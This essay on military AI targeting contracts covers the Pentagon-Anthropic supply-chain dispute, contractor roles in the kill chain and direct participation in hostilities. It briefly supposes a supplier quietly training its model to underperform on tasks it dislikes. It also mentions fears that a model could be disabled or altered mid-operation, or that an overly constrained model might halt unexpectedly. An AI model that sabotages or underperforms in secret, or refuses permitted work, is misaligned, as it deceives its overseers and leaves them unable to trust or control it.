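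Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Barack Obama, encouraged the agreements in some cases, but he told the Bulletin that a badly written one can make it "very hard to hold the contractor accountable". The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many of the agreements it had signed, and congressional auditors still found its records poor in September 2025. Hegseth has defended faster buying, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He may be right about a drone that arrives two years sooner, but a weak contract for targeting software is itself an operational risk, because the contract is one of the few ways to make the supplier explain an error.

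### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's penalty

The Pentagon has shown that it will punish a supplier it depends on. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its bans on military customers using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but dropped most of its other restrictions.

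On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

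The government's first argument was about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which belong to elected leaders and the people they appoint. This argument resembles Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have the right to be wrong.

Emil Michael, the under secretary, added a security argument, writing that a language model is a black box that could hide biases and that a hostile supplier might disable or alter it during an operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission for exceptions to its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation.

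Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Anthropic also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the military's prompts or change a model after delivery. At a hearing in May, covered in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could stop buying a model it distrusts, and that Congress requires officials to consider such milder measures first. The government's lawyer said that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

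Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, and that the law concerned sabotage by an adversary. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. She also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on a contract.

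On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

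The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's ruling protects the company's business with other agencies and with contractors outside military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges had not yet decided when his article appeared on 20 November.

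The case fits Feaver's condition awkwardly because Anthropic refused openly. Its refusal was certain to be noticed, so it faced the whole penalty. A company that accepted the Pentagon's terms and quietly trained its model to do badly at tasks the company disliked would be penalized only if somebody found out. Punishing open refusal this heavily makes concealment more attractive. The government could answer that a supplier with scruples about lawful orders is dangerous in wartime even if it is open about them, and the appeals court's majority accepted something close to that.

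The same condition can be used to test whether Anthropic could check the Pentagon. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them through the software or see how the military used Claude, so it had almost no chance of detecting a breach and relied on the Pentagon's good faith. "Veto power" therefore exaggerated the written terms. A duty to phone the company for exceptions would have been closer to a veto, if Michael's account of that meeting is right.

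The penalty also created difficulties for the government. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and US forces kept using Claude through Maven. Michael admitted, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on another model in its classified systems. The department missed its end-of-August target for removing Claude because so many systems contained it, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that draws on the BBC. By mid-October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir sells its software as able to work with any model, so he had a reason to call the change painless.

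Dependence on Anthropic delayed the penalty by several months but did not prevent it. Palantir would be harder to remove because Claude was one component connected to Palantir's software, and the data feeds, maps and approval steps also connect to it.

None of the government's stated reasons was that Claude had contributed to a wrong targeting recommendation. Suppliers have learned from the case what may happen if they refuse the Pentagon's terms, but not what would happen if their software helped to put a school on a target list. One of Michael's complaints, that an executive asked how the military had used the company's product, could discourage useful questions. The court record does not show whether the executive was trying to interfere or doing what a responsible supplier should do after a strike.

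The label, which Lin later struck down, also had gaps. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately. Analysts could thus have had to stop using Claude to answer questions while contractors still used it to write the code for the analysts' screens.

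### Executives in uniform

If officers know too little to check a software company, the Army can recruit people who know more. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives into a new reserve unit called Detachment 201: Sankar, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, explained the decision by saying, "We need to go faster." Quartz reports that the four would serve about 120 hours a year, skip basic training, do some of the work remotely, advise on AI systems and help recruit other specialists.

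In Feaver's terms, a good argument for the unit is that it raises the chance of detection, the part of the condition that the Army finds hardest to improve by itself. Someone who has run a large engineering team can tell when a supplier exaggerates, knows which tests a careful company would run, and can teach officers what to ask.

Critics objected that the four executives could use the post to help their companies. Army Technology argued that the arrangement gives technology firms early knowledge of what the military will need and lets them influence purchases from which they profit. The Army's safeguard was that none of the four would work on projects involving his own employer. Federal criminal law also forbids officials, including reserve officers on duty, to take part in particular matters in which they have a financial interest, so Army Technology overstated its case when it added that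 no formal mechanism limits the executives' influence.

Those rules work better on specific contracts than on general advice. Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023, two years before his commission, that the Pentagon should be more comfortable with Other Transaction agreements. A reservist could repeat that advice to a general without naming a company or working on his employer's project, and Palantir would still benefit, along with other technology firms. The rules also allow an executive who is barred from judging his own company's product to judge a rival's, and he might know the subject well but want the rival to fail.

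The Army's penalty for breaking the rules is weak. Losing a commission that takes up three working weeks a year would embarrass an executive, but the loss would be small compared with a senior post and a large shareholding. Military law applies to the four while they are on duty, and a criminal conflict-of-interest charge would hurt, but somebody would first have to learn what they had said and to whom.

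Little is public about their advice since then, and neither Quartz nor the Bulletin reports that any of the four steered a contract to his employer. The safeguard depends on where each man works, and by July 2026, according to the Bulletin, Weil had moved from OpenAI to Meta, so the Army would have had to revise the list of projects closed to him. Sankar still holds his post at Palantir, which supplies Maven to the Pentagon. In October he announced, as a Palantir executive, that the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's models. By then he had also become an officer in the Army Reserve.

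## What contractors may lawfully do and whose orders they follow

A general can give Shyam Sankar orders while he is on duty as an Army reservist, but has to go through a contract when he is back at Palantir. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Contract Support Outside the United States* (2024), an instruction on contractors abroad, someone who is both a reservist and a contractor carries a separate identity card for each role. An engineer with just the contractor's card may do only some kinds of work in a headquarters, and takes orders from a different set of people than a soldier there does.

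### Work that only the government may do

US law bars federal agencies from hiring contractors to perform inherently governmental functions. Congress defined these in 1998 as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. The definition is close to circular, so officials rely on lists and tests.

The main list of inherently governmental functions, which contractors may not perform, is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. The Trump administration is rewriting that regulation. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*, from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses in its documents), directs Pentagon contracting officers to use the new text from 1 February 2026. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, has 20 examples, including commanding military forces, directing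 and controlling intelligence operations, and directing federal employees. Neither it nor the older wording, *7.503 Policy*, lists combat or targeting. Combat is one of 24 examples in separate 2011 guidance from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *OFPP Issues Final Guidance on the Performance of Inherently Governmental Functions*. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction still relies on that guidance.

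The rewrite changed little of substance. Under the older text, permitted work "may approach being in that category", meaning inherently governmental, because of how a contractor performs it or how officials manage it; under the new text, it may "cross the line into that category". Both texts require the official who wants a service to state in writing, before the contract goes ahead, that none of the work is inherently governmental. That official should pay most attention to how far the circumstances restrict the discretion, decision-making and accountability of the government staff who will use the contractor's work.

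For the Pentagon, the official must also apply an instruction called *Policy and Procedures for Determining Workforce Mix*. The department issued it in 2010, seven years before Project Maven began, and last amended it in December 2017. The Department of War's official index, *DoW Issuances*, still listed that version in September 2026. Charles Kels, an Air Force Reserve lawyer, explains the instruction's main rule in *Contractors in the "Kill Chain"?* (Kels 2016). Only the military may conduct combat operations, which the department defines as "deliberate destructive and/or disruptive action" against enemy forces or other military objectives. The instruction does not count technical advice on operating weapons, or other support that involves no discretion, as combat operations.

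Contractors may support an intelligence operation but may not direct one. The 2024 instruction allows contractors abroad to provide surveillance and reconnaissance support, communications, equipment maintenance and munitions transport, although an official must review each service case by case. It does not mention targeting. Together, these rules mean that a contractor may not approve a strike, fire the weapon or run the targeting cell, but may collect and analyse the information that the cell uses.

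The Pentagon is stricter about contractors who help it buy things. It may hire a company to help evaluate another contractor's performance only if its own staff cannot reasonably do the work themselves but will oversee it and deal with any conflict of interest. Those conditions apply to a list of support tasks that includes drafting regulations, inspection and legal advice, but not intelligence analysis or targeting.

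The written statement may also be missing if the Pentagon buys software under an Other Transaction agreement, because the acquisition regulation does not govern those agreements. An official using one can still apply the workforce instruction, but the regulation does not require the official to write down the answer.

### Contractors in drone operations

The Pentagon faced a similar problem early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, when the armed forces had too few trained people to fly their new surveillance drones. Contractors made up most of the teams sent to maintain and operate the drones, according to Clanahan's *Wielding a "very long, people-intensive spear"* (2013). A single mission could involve hundreds of people, many of them contractors.

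Clanahan, an Air Force major, followed a drone crew's work through the kill chain, the military's term for the six steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. Once the crew had located a target and were tracking it, he saw their role change from mostly watching to coordinating with the people who would attack. Many in the drone community believed that contractors worked outside the kill chain, but Clanahan doubted that it was so easy to say who was inside it and asked whether it consisted only of the person who released the missile. He accepted contractors as mechanics but wanted the government to keep offensive combat functions.

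*Contracting Civilians for Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Operations* (Haider, 2016) reports that by 2016 contractors were doing nearly every job in drone operations except designating targets and firing weapons. Haider, a German officer at a NATO-accredited air power centre, describes a strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. A drone had followed three vehicles through the night. Video screeners and intelligence analysts reported 21 men of military age with possible weapons, linguists reported intercepted calls about a Taliban unit preparing to attack, and the ground commander called for an airstrike. The strike killed at least 15 civilians, including three children, and wounded 12. The main video screener worked in Florida for a contractor. The military did not discipline her, and Haider comments that it could not have done much because she was a civilian.

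He does not say she made a mistake that deserved punishment, and the commander had other evidence. But nobody in the chain of command could have required her to account for her analysis, as they could have required a sergeant to.

In November 2015 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Air Force had hired companies to fly surveillance patrols with Reaper drones, a type that can carry weapons. Critics questioned whether that was legal, but Kels thought they had overstated the problem. He argued that the law of war does not forbid civilians to take part in fighting, but those who do lose their protection from attack while they are fighting and lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. This does not settle when an engineer in a headquarters is taking part in fighting. Kels also separated two tests that people tend to merge. International law determines whether a civilian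 is taking a direct part in hostilities, and American purchasing law determines whether the government may hire a company for the job. Because the Pentagon defines combat narrowly, a contractor's task might count as taking a direct part in hostilities and still be lawful to buy.

Haider agrees that international law contains no ban. He objects that contracting blurs the distinction between fighters and civilians on which the protection of all civilians depends. An enemy who learns that civilians run the surveillance has more reason to suspect other civilians. He also reads the kill chain broadly, so any job directly related to its six steps could count as causing the harm. He recommends that governments decide which services to contract out by asking whether the work could draw civilians into the fighting.

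Kels has the stronger narrow legal argument, and Clanahan went too far when he wrote that international law prohibits civilians from taking a direct part in hostilities. But a contract can be legal and still leave nobody able to question the analyst, as happened in Uruzgan. Even Kels urged agencies to be very cautious about putting civilians in this position, and to tell them what legal authority and protection they have.

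La Rue (2022), then a law student and Pentagon contracting officer, reported in *Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain* that US Cyber Command used contractors only in the early phases of its operations, and argued that existing law would let them support every phase. But he would limit this wider role to short-term operations below the level of armed force. He excluded major conflicts, the kind in which Maven's engineers work, because private participation in them makes command harder and raises the risk of escalation.

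### Where a threshold or a ranking rule falls

The drone rules divided work by task, so contractors could fly surveillance patrols but not fire missiles. An engineer who lowers a detection threshold changes which buildings and vehicles an officer will consider attacking, even though the work looks like maintenance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) explains that the 2011 guidance kept the statutory definition of an inherently governmental function and added two tests. The first covers work that by its nature uses sovereign power, such as commanding troops, but not changing a number in a settings file. Under the second, work is inherently governmental if the person doing it uses discretion to commit the government to one of several courses of action, unless officials have already set a range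 of acceptable choices and keep meaningful oversight or final approval. A contractor can also go too far by producing work so extensive, or so nearly finished, that it pre-empts the official's decision.

Suppose a command's written rule lets engineers set the confidence threshold for vehicles anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85, and an operations officer reviews each change the next morning. An engineer who lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75 is providing a technical service. Without the rule and the review, an engineer who makes the same change is making a decision that nobody in government has approved about how many false alarms the command will accept for each extra target. The engineer performs the same task in both cases, so a list of permitted tasks cannot distinguish between them.

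A serious counterargument is that companies have always made choices of this kind inside weapons. The programmers of a missile's guidance system decide how closely an object must resemble a ship before the missile turns towards it, and nobody considers that an exercise of command. But the government tests and accepts a missile before using it, and the regulation lists accepting or rejecting a contractor's product as a governmental function. When an engineer changes a threshold overnight, the change may reach the analysts without anyone having accepted it.

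A ranking rule can come closer to a decision than a threshold does. If the software sorts possible weapons by time to strike, the officer still sees the alternatives. But if it sorts 60 nominated targets and there are aircraft for only 40, the rule determines which 20 drop out unless somebody reorders the list. Commanders are supposed to set those priorities. An engineer who turns "most urgent" into a formula is interpreting the commander's guidance, which is uncomfortably close to determining agency policy, another item on the regulation's list. The sensible place to draw the line is at approval. If an officer with authority over the priorities has seen, understood and adopted the formula, the engineer has supplied analysis.

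The written statement misses most of this because officials make it only when they submit or modify a description of the work. Nothing prompts an official who certifies "configure and maintain the system" in January to look again in June, when an engineer changes what the system shows. If the work crosses the line, the fault lies with the agency, because the regulation makes the agency head responsible for preventing such contracts and sets no penalty for the engineer.

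### Who may give an engineer orders

A company engineer in a headquarters deals with at least four people who may want something done.

Formally, the commander has the least power over the engineer's work. Under the 2024 instruction, commanders and their units "may not direct defense contractors or contractor personnel to perform the contract". The contract also does not let a commander attach the engineer to a unit or exercise operational control, the usual military authority to assign tasks. The commander can bar people from the base, impose safety rules that everyone there must follow, and use any other powers commanders have over civilians near military operations. If a contractor's conduct puts the mission at risk, the commander is to raise it with the contracting officer.

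Only the contracting officer can bind the government to the company, and the contract is the only legal basis for the relationship between the two. The contracting officer can change or end the contract and refuse to accept the company's work, but might know nothing about detection models. A contracting officer's representative, normally someone in or near the unit that uses the service, monitors the work and reports on it but cannot change the terms.

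The employer instructs the engineer in the ordinary sense. Its site manager can tell the engineer to make a change, refuse one, or go home.

A well-drafted contract makes this arrangement workable for a team that is supposed to respond to soldiers within hours. If the company has promised to adjust the software at users' request, a sergeant who asks for an adjustment is using the service, not managing the company's staff. For this reason, the soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who took their complaints about an algorithm straight to its developers were probably acting within the rules. The contract must also state minimum professional and technical standards, so the Pentagon could use it to require tests before any change goes live.

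If officers supervise the engineer all day, as they would a member of their own staff, they risk turning the arrangement into a personal services contract, in which a contractor effectively works as a government employee. The Pentagon may sign such contracts only with specific legal authority, and the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 37* sets out when it has that authority. Three of the permitted uses fit targeting work well: services that individuals provide outside the United States, direct support for a defence intelligence organisation, and direct support for special operations command. A senior contracting official must find that the need is urgent or unique and that no other way of meeting it is practical.

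A personal services contract would let officers direct the engineer, but the acquisition regulation's section on inherently governmental functions does not apply to personal services contracts that have a legal basis. Combat probably stays off limits, because the Pentagon's supplement separately forbids contracts for work that the Pentagon exempts from private performance, with no exception for personal services contracts. Under such a contract, however, the regulation would no longer require anyone to record how far the engineer's work narrows an officer's choices.

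### When military law and US criminal law reach contractors

Soldiers are subject to military law wherever they are. Contractors come under it only when they serve with or accompany the armed forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation, a legal category that covers most recent American wars. Congress added contingency operations in 2006. Two years later the Army court-martialled Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter working for a contractor in Iraq, over a fight in which he stabbed a colleague. The highest military appeals court upheld the conviction in 2012, partly because he was not an American citizen. A court-martial of an American engineer would be more open to challenge, because the Supreme Court sharply limited military trials of civilians in a series of decisions that began in 1957.

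The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 lets federal prosecutors try contractors in ordinary American courts for conduct abroad that would carry more than a year in prison at home. It does not cover citizens or residents of the host country, whom local courts can try. Prosecutors used it against guards from the security company Blackwater who shot dead 14 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. A jury convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

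Both cases involved deliberate violence by people at the scene. Neither law makes it a crime to configure software badly, and no prosecutor appears to have used either against a technician over a targeting error.

The law that applies to a contractor depends heavily on where they work. The video screener in the Uruzgan case was in Florida, so she was not in the field with the armed forces and had done nothing outside the United States. Ordinary American criminal law applied to her, but it has little to do with how carefully someone describes a video. An engineer who adjusts Maven from North Carolina during a war in the Middle East is in the same position. In April 2025 the Pentagon amended *DoDD 3020.49* (2020), its general policy on contractor support, to cover homeland defence and help for civil authorities inside the United States. The change did not make contractors at home subject to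 courts-martial.

### A request at two in the morning

Suppose a major is running the night shift of a targeting cell in the Gulf during a war, with the hypothetical detector described earlier on its strict setting. The major fears that it is missing launchers and asks a company engineer to make it show more possible targets. Loosening the setting would raise the number of harmless objects on the list from 98 to 294. If the staff wrongly accept one in fifty of these false flags, mistaken recommendations would rise from about two to about six.

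The engineer should first check whether the contract covers the request. If the company has agreed to adjust thresholds when users ask, within limits set by the command, the engineer can go ahead. If not, the major is ordering a change to the contract, which only the contracting officer can make, and that officer is probably off duty several time zones away. If the engineer makes the change anyway, the company may struggle to get paid for the work, and nobody with authority has accepted the result.

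If a major only says "Show me more," the engineer has to decide how many false alarms the cell will accept. The engineer can return that decision by explaining how each setting would change the list of recommended targets and asking the major which one to use. An officer has then made the choice, although the major may also need the commander's permission to accept that much risk.

Suppose the engineer refuses because nobody has tested the loose setting on this terrain. The major could charge a sergeant who refused with disobeying an order. The engineer would have to obey an order to put on body armour or leave the building, but probably not one to change the threshold. The major can wake the company's site manager, who may tell the engineer to comply. The major can also bar the engineer from the headquarters, but that would leave the night shift with no one who can fix the software.

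| Who is at the keyboard | Can the major order the change? | Can a court-martial try this person? | Which US criminal law applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineer in the Gulf | No, but the contract may oblige the company to respond | Possibly, in a declared war or contingency | The 2000 act, for serious offences |
| Company engineer in Florida | No, but the contract may oblige the company to respond | Almost certainly not | Ordinary federal and state law |
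| Government civilian in the Gulf | Yes, if the major supervises the civilian | Possibly, in a declared war or contingency | The 2000 act, for serious offences |
| Uniformed programmer | Yes | Yes, anywhere | Mainly military law |

Suppose the engineer agrees, and one of the extra flags is a clinic, which the cell recommends striking and the commander approves. The contract must require the company's staff to report possible violations of the law of war to the commander of the unit they accompany, or to an office the commander has chosen. The engineer may see only a software setting that performed badly and a strike that everyone involved believed was lawful. An engineer who sees it that way has no violation to report, and has no duty to tell the commander what happened at two in the morning unless the contract also requires reports of software faults.

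## When an engineer counts as taking part in the fighting

An engineer who loosens a detector at a major's request may lose a civilian's protection from attack, even if an American contract allows the work. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but lawyers generally regard the rule as customary law, which binds both.

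Whether an engineer loses protection from attack does not depend on fault. An engineer who helps with an accurate and lawful strike can lose it, while one whose careless coding months earlier led to a strike on a clinic may keep it.

### The Red Cross's three tests

No treaty defines taking a "direct part" in hostilities. Lawyers usually start from *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009 after five years of work with nearly 50 experts. The experts did not reach a consensus, and the guidance does not bind states. Under the guidance, an act must pass three tests to count as direct participation.

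The first test is the threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure legally protected people or destroy legally protected property. The harm need not happen, so a civilian who sends an air force the position of enemy troops passes this test even if the bombs miss.

The second is direct causation, which means the act must cause the harm in one step or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. In a drone strike, few of the people involved cause any harm by themselves, but the ICRC counts the operators, the crews collecting data, the person who marks the target and the commander. Work that only builds up or maintains an army's ability to fight does not count. A lookout in an ambush takes a direct part and a worker in an ammunition factory does not, even though the army could more easily do without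 one lookout than without ammunition.

The third test, which lawyers call belligerent nexus, requires that the act's purpose be to support one side of the conflict by harming the other. An engineer's private motives are irrelevant. The ICRC makes an exception for people who have no idea of their role, such as a driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a bomb.

Preparation for an attack is the hardest part to classify. Under the guidance, someone who loads bombs onto an aircraft for an attack takes a direct part, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew choose their target in flight. Moving bombs from a factory to a storehouse for later use does not count as direct participation, and neither does preparing a general campaign of unspecified operations.

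### Three engineers

| Engineer | Likely to harm the enemy? | Direct cause? | Purpose is to help one side? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains general code at company offices | Only remotely | No | Often not, because civilian customers use the same code | Protected |
| Retrains a detector for a campaign | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Helps a targeting cell during strikes | Yes | Yes, if the help is for those strikes | Yes | Taking part while the work lasts |

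An engineer who works at the company's offices is the easiest case to judge. If the engineer repairs mapping code used by an army, a hospital group and an airline, the army may depend on that code, but the repair is not part of any particular military operation.

The case of an engineer in the targeting cell is nearly as clear. The ICRC's examples of direct participation include identifying and marking targets, analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces, and helping troops carry out a specific operation. An engineer who rewrites a filter so the cell can find the launchers it intends to hit that night does something very similar. An engineer who makes the same change remotely from North Carolina also takes part, because distance makes no difference.

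By the same reasoning, an engineer who sits in that headquarters and repairs its payroll system remains a protected civilian. That status offers less protection there, though, because the enemy may lawfully attack the headquarters itself. The attacker would have to count the engineer's likely death as civilian harm when judging whether the attack was proportionate, but could still go ahead if it was.

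Retraining a detector is a borderline case. If the new model is for a set of strikes the next morning, the engineer's work resembles loading bombs onto an aircraft, but if it goes to every headquarters for use over the coming months, the work is more like filling a storehouse. The engineer might do the same job in both cases, without knowing how soon anyone will use the model.

### Palantir's staff

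In *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral candidate at Newcastle University, applies the three tests to Palantir's employees. She concludes that most are protected, including engineers who work on general AI infrastructure, data scientists who specialise in general intelligence, and human resources staff. She warns against treating the company's defence contracts and its chief executive's statements as evidence about each employee, since some maintain software for health services.

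She thinks a smaller group loses protection while it works. These employees operate Maven or Gotham, another Palantir system, to supply real-time tactical intelligence for specific military operations. In her view, an engineer who helps operate these systems in the campaign against Iran may also be preparing a "predetermined operation", even without knowing which strikes will follow, because the American targeting campaign is itself the operation. The same could apply to staff in units that focus on Iranian people, objects or territory. An engineer who retrains a detector to recognise Iranian launchers would probably count.

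Keskin Kalyon supports this step with an example from Nils Melzer, the lawyer who prepared the Red Cross guidance. In his example, someone who trains a fighter for a planned attack can take a direct part without knowing exactly when or where it will happen. But that trainer is preparing a person for a particular attack, whereas the American campaign consisted of thousands of strikes, which makes it much more like the general campaign of unspecified operations that the guidance excludes. She presents her reading as balanced, but it covers more people than the guidance does.

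### How critical the work is

Michael Schmitt, the law professor who defended American intelligence sharing with Ukraine, took part in the Red Cross meetings and became one of the guidance's main critics. He argues in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) that requiring harm to follow in a single causal step is too strict, and that the tests wrongly ignore acts that strengthen one's own side. His example is repairing a damaged runway at a forward airfield so that aircraft can take off. An engineer who gets Maven working again after it crashes mid-battle is in much the same position.

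Schmitt would still exclude general fundraising and most recruitment. He would count capacity-building as taking part in the fighting if it can be linked to specific operations, or types of operations, that are "relatively imminent". Retraining a detector overnight for the next day's strikes on launchers fits that description, even if nobody has yet chosen which launchers to hit, but maintaining general code does not.

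He has also proposed a broader test based on how critical an act is to the direct use of violence against the enemy. According to Keskin Kalyon, he used this reasoning to argue that the Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel targeted in 2025 may have been taking a direct part in the fighting, because some weapons matter far more than others. Most writers would accept this only if the scientists had joined a specific military operation.

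Schmitt has a point that the guidance can give odd results. A lookout whom nobody needed loses protection, while an engineer whose model found half the targets in a campaign may keep it. His test would remove that oddity, but it sets no clear limit on whom a belligerent may attack. Melzer objects that a government could apply it to suit itself, and Keskin Kalyon adds that it could expose any specialist with critical expertise at a company that helps an army choose targets. Under the test, a company's advertising could also be used as evidence against its staff. Russia, for example, could have cited Alex Karp's claim about targeting in Ukraine.

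### How many civilians a broad reading exposes

*Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) compares the Red Cross's narrow reading of direct participation in hostilities with the broad one in the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which includes acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. Workers in a distant munitions factory remain protected under both readings, but the paper finds that the broad one could cover engineers who make emergency repairs to military communications during an operation. It also cites the US Army's law school for the view that a contractor who works with troops every day to make a weapon system more effective takes a direct part. Iran could quote that opinion against American engineers who sit beside officers and improve Maven.

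The two readings also differ on how long the loss of protection lasts. Under the narrow one, an engineer regains protection after finishing the work and leaving the operation. Under the American manual, someone who takes part repeatedly does not regain it between shifts, so the enemy could lawfully attack the engineer asleep in a hotel. Supporters of this rule say the alternative is a revolving door that lets a fighter attack at night and be immune every morning. That argument is reasonable for someone who plants bombs, the kind of case American officials had in mind after 2001. It is less persuasive for a technician, and an attack on the hotel could also harm other guests.

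The number of employees an enemy could lawfully single out for attack varies widely between the readings. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 employees. Twenty are engineers who help targeting cells in two equal shifts, 80 retrain models for the campaign, and 900 do general work. Under the narrow reading, if the retraining is not part of a specific operation, the number is about ten at any one time. If retraining counts as taking part in the fighting and people who do such work repeatedly lose protection around the clock, the number rises to 100. A test based on how critical the work is might add some of the 900.

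Hathaway and colleagues want the United States to reconsider its broad reading, and want governments that invite civilians to help in a war to warn them of the risks. A fair objection to the narrow reading is that it lets an army give vital work to people whom its enemy may not attack. But an enemy can rarely tell from outside which engineer retrained a model and which one fixed the payroll, and the ICRC says an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a civilian is protected. The narrow reading therefore seems safer for the engineer who retrains a detector, unless evidence ties the work to particular strikes.

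### Iran's list of eighteen companies

On 31 March 2026, a month into the war, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps named 18 companies as legitimate targets. It called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). In the translation in Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms*, the Guards said the companies should expect to lose some of their "related units" for every assassination in Iran, starting at 8pm Tehran time the next day. They advised employees to leave their workplaces immediately and residents to stay at least a kilometre away.

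Of the 18 companies that Iran's Revolutionary Guards named as military targets, 16 are American, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, Boeing and GE, according to the list in TechRepublic's *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms*. The other two, G42 and Spire Solutions, are from the United Arab Emirates. Headlines such as that of The Next Web's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) were therefore not quite right to describe all 18 as American technology companies. The list included Palantir. It omitted Anthropic, although Maven was running its model at the time, and Amazon, although Iranian drones had hit its data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March.

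The declaration does not legally justify attacking employees. People lose protection through their own specific acts, so a company's involvement does not mean that its whole workforce is taking a direct part in hostilities. The threat to respond to each assassination also amounts to retaliation, whereas the legal test depends on what a person is doing at the time of the attack.

Different rules apply to buildings. A data centre that serves military operations can be a lawful target, but the attacker must still count the civilians inside when weighing expected harm against military advantage. Warning employees to leave may save lives, but those who stay are still civilians.

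Iran's later threats focused on facilities. In July, satellite images supported its claim to have struck Amazon data centres (The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*). Iran said it was targeting Amazon's Bahrain hub because the company supported the US military's use of AI. In October, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities if the war escalated sharply again (Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026)). In late November, Iran's top security official told CNN that the targets would include AI facilities still under construction in the Middle East (i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026)).

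### Civilians who travel with an army

The Third Geneva Convention normally classes an engineer in a headquarters abroad as a person who accompanies the armed forces without being a member of them. The treaty's examples include war correspondents, supply contractors and civilian members of military aircraft crews. The armed forces must have authorised such people to accompany them and given them an identity card. If the enemy captures them in a war between states, they are entitled to prisoner-of-war status. Their captors must treat them humanely, may not punish them merely for being with the army, and must release them when active hostilities end. An engineer who works on Maven from an office in Florida is not accompanying the force and has no such status.

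The ICRC notes that prisoner-of-war status does not give these civilians a soldier's immunity, so the enemy can prosecute them under its own criminal law. An engineer who helped a targeting cell find a barracks could be charged with murder in the enemy's courts even if the strike complied with the law of war, while a uniformed programmer who did the same work could not.

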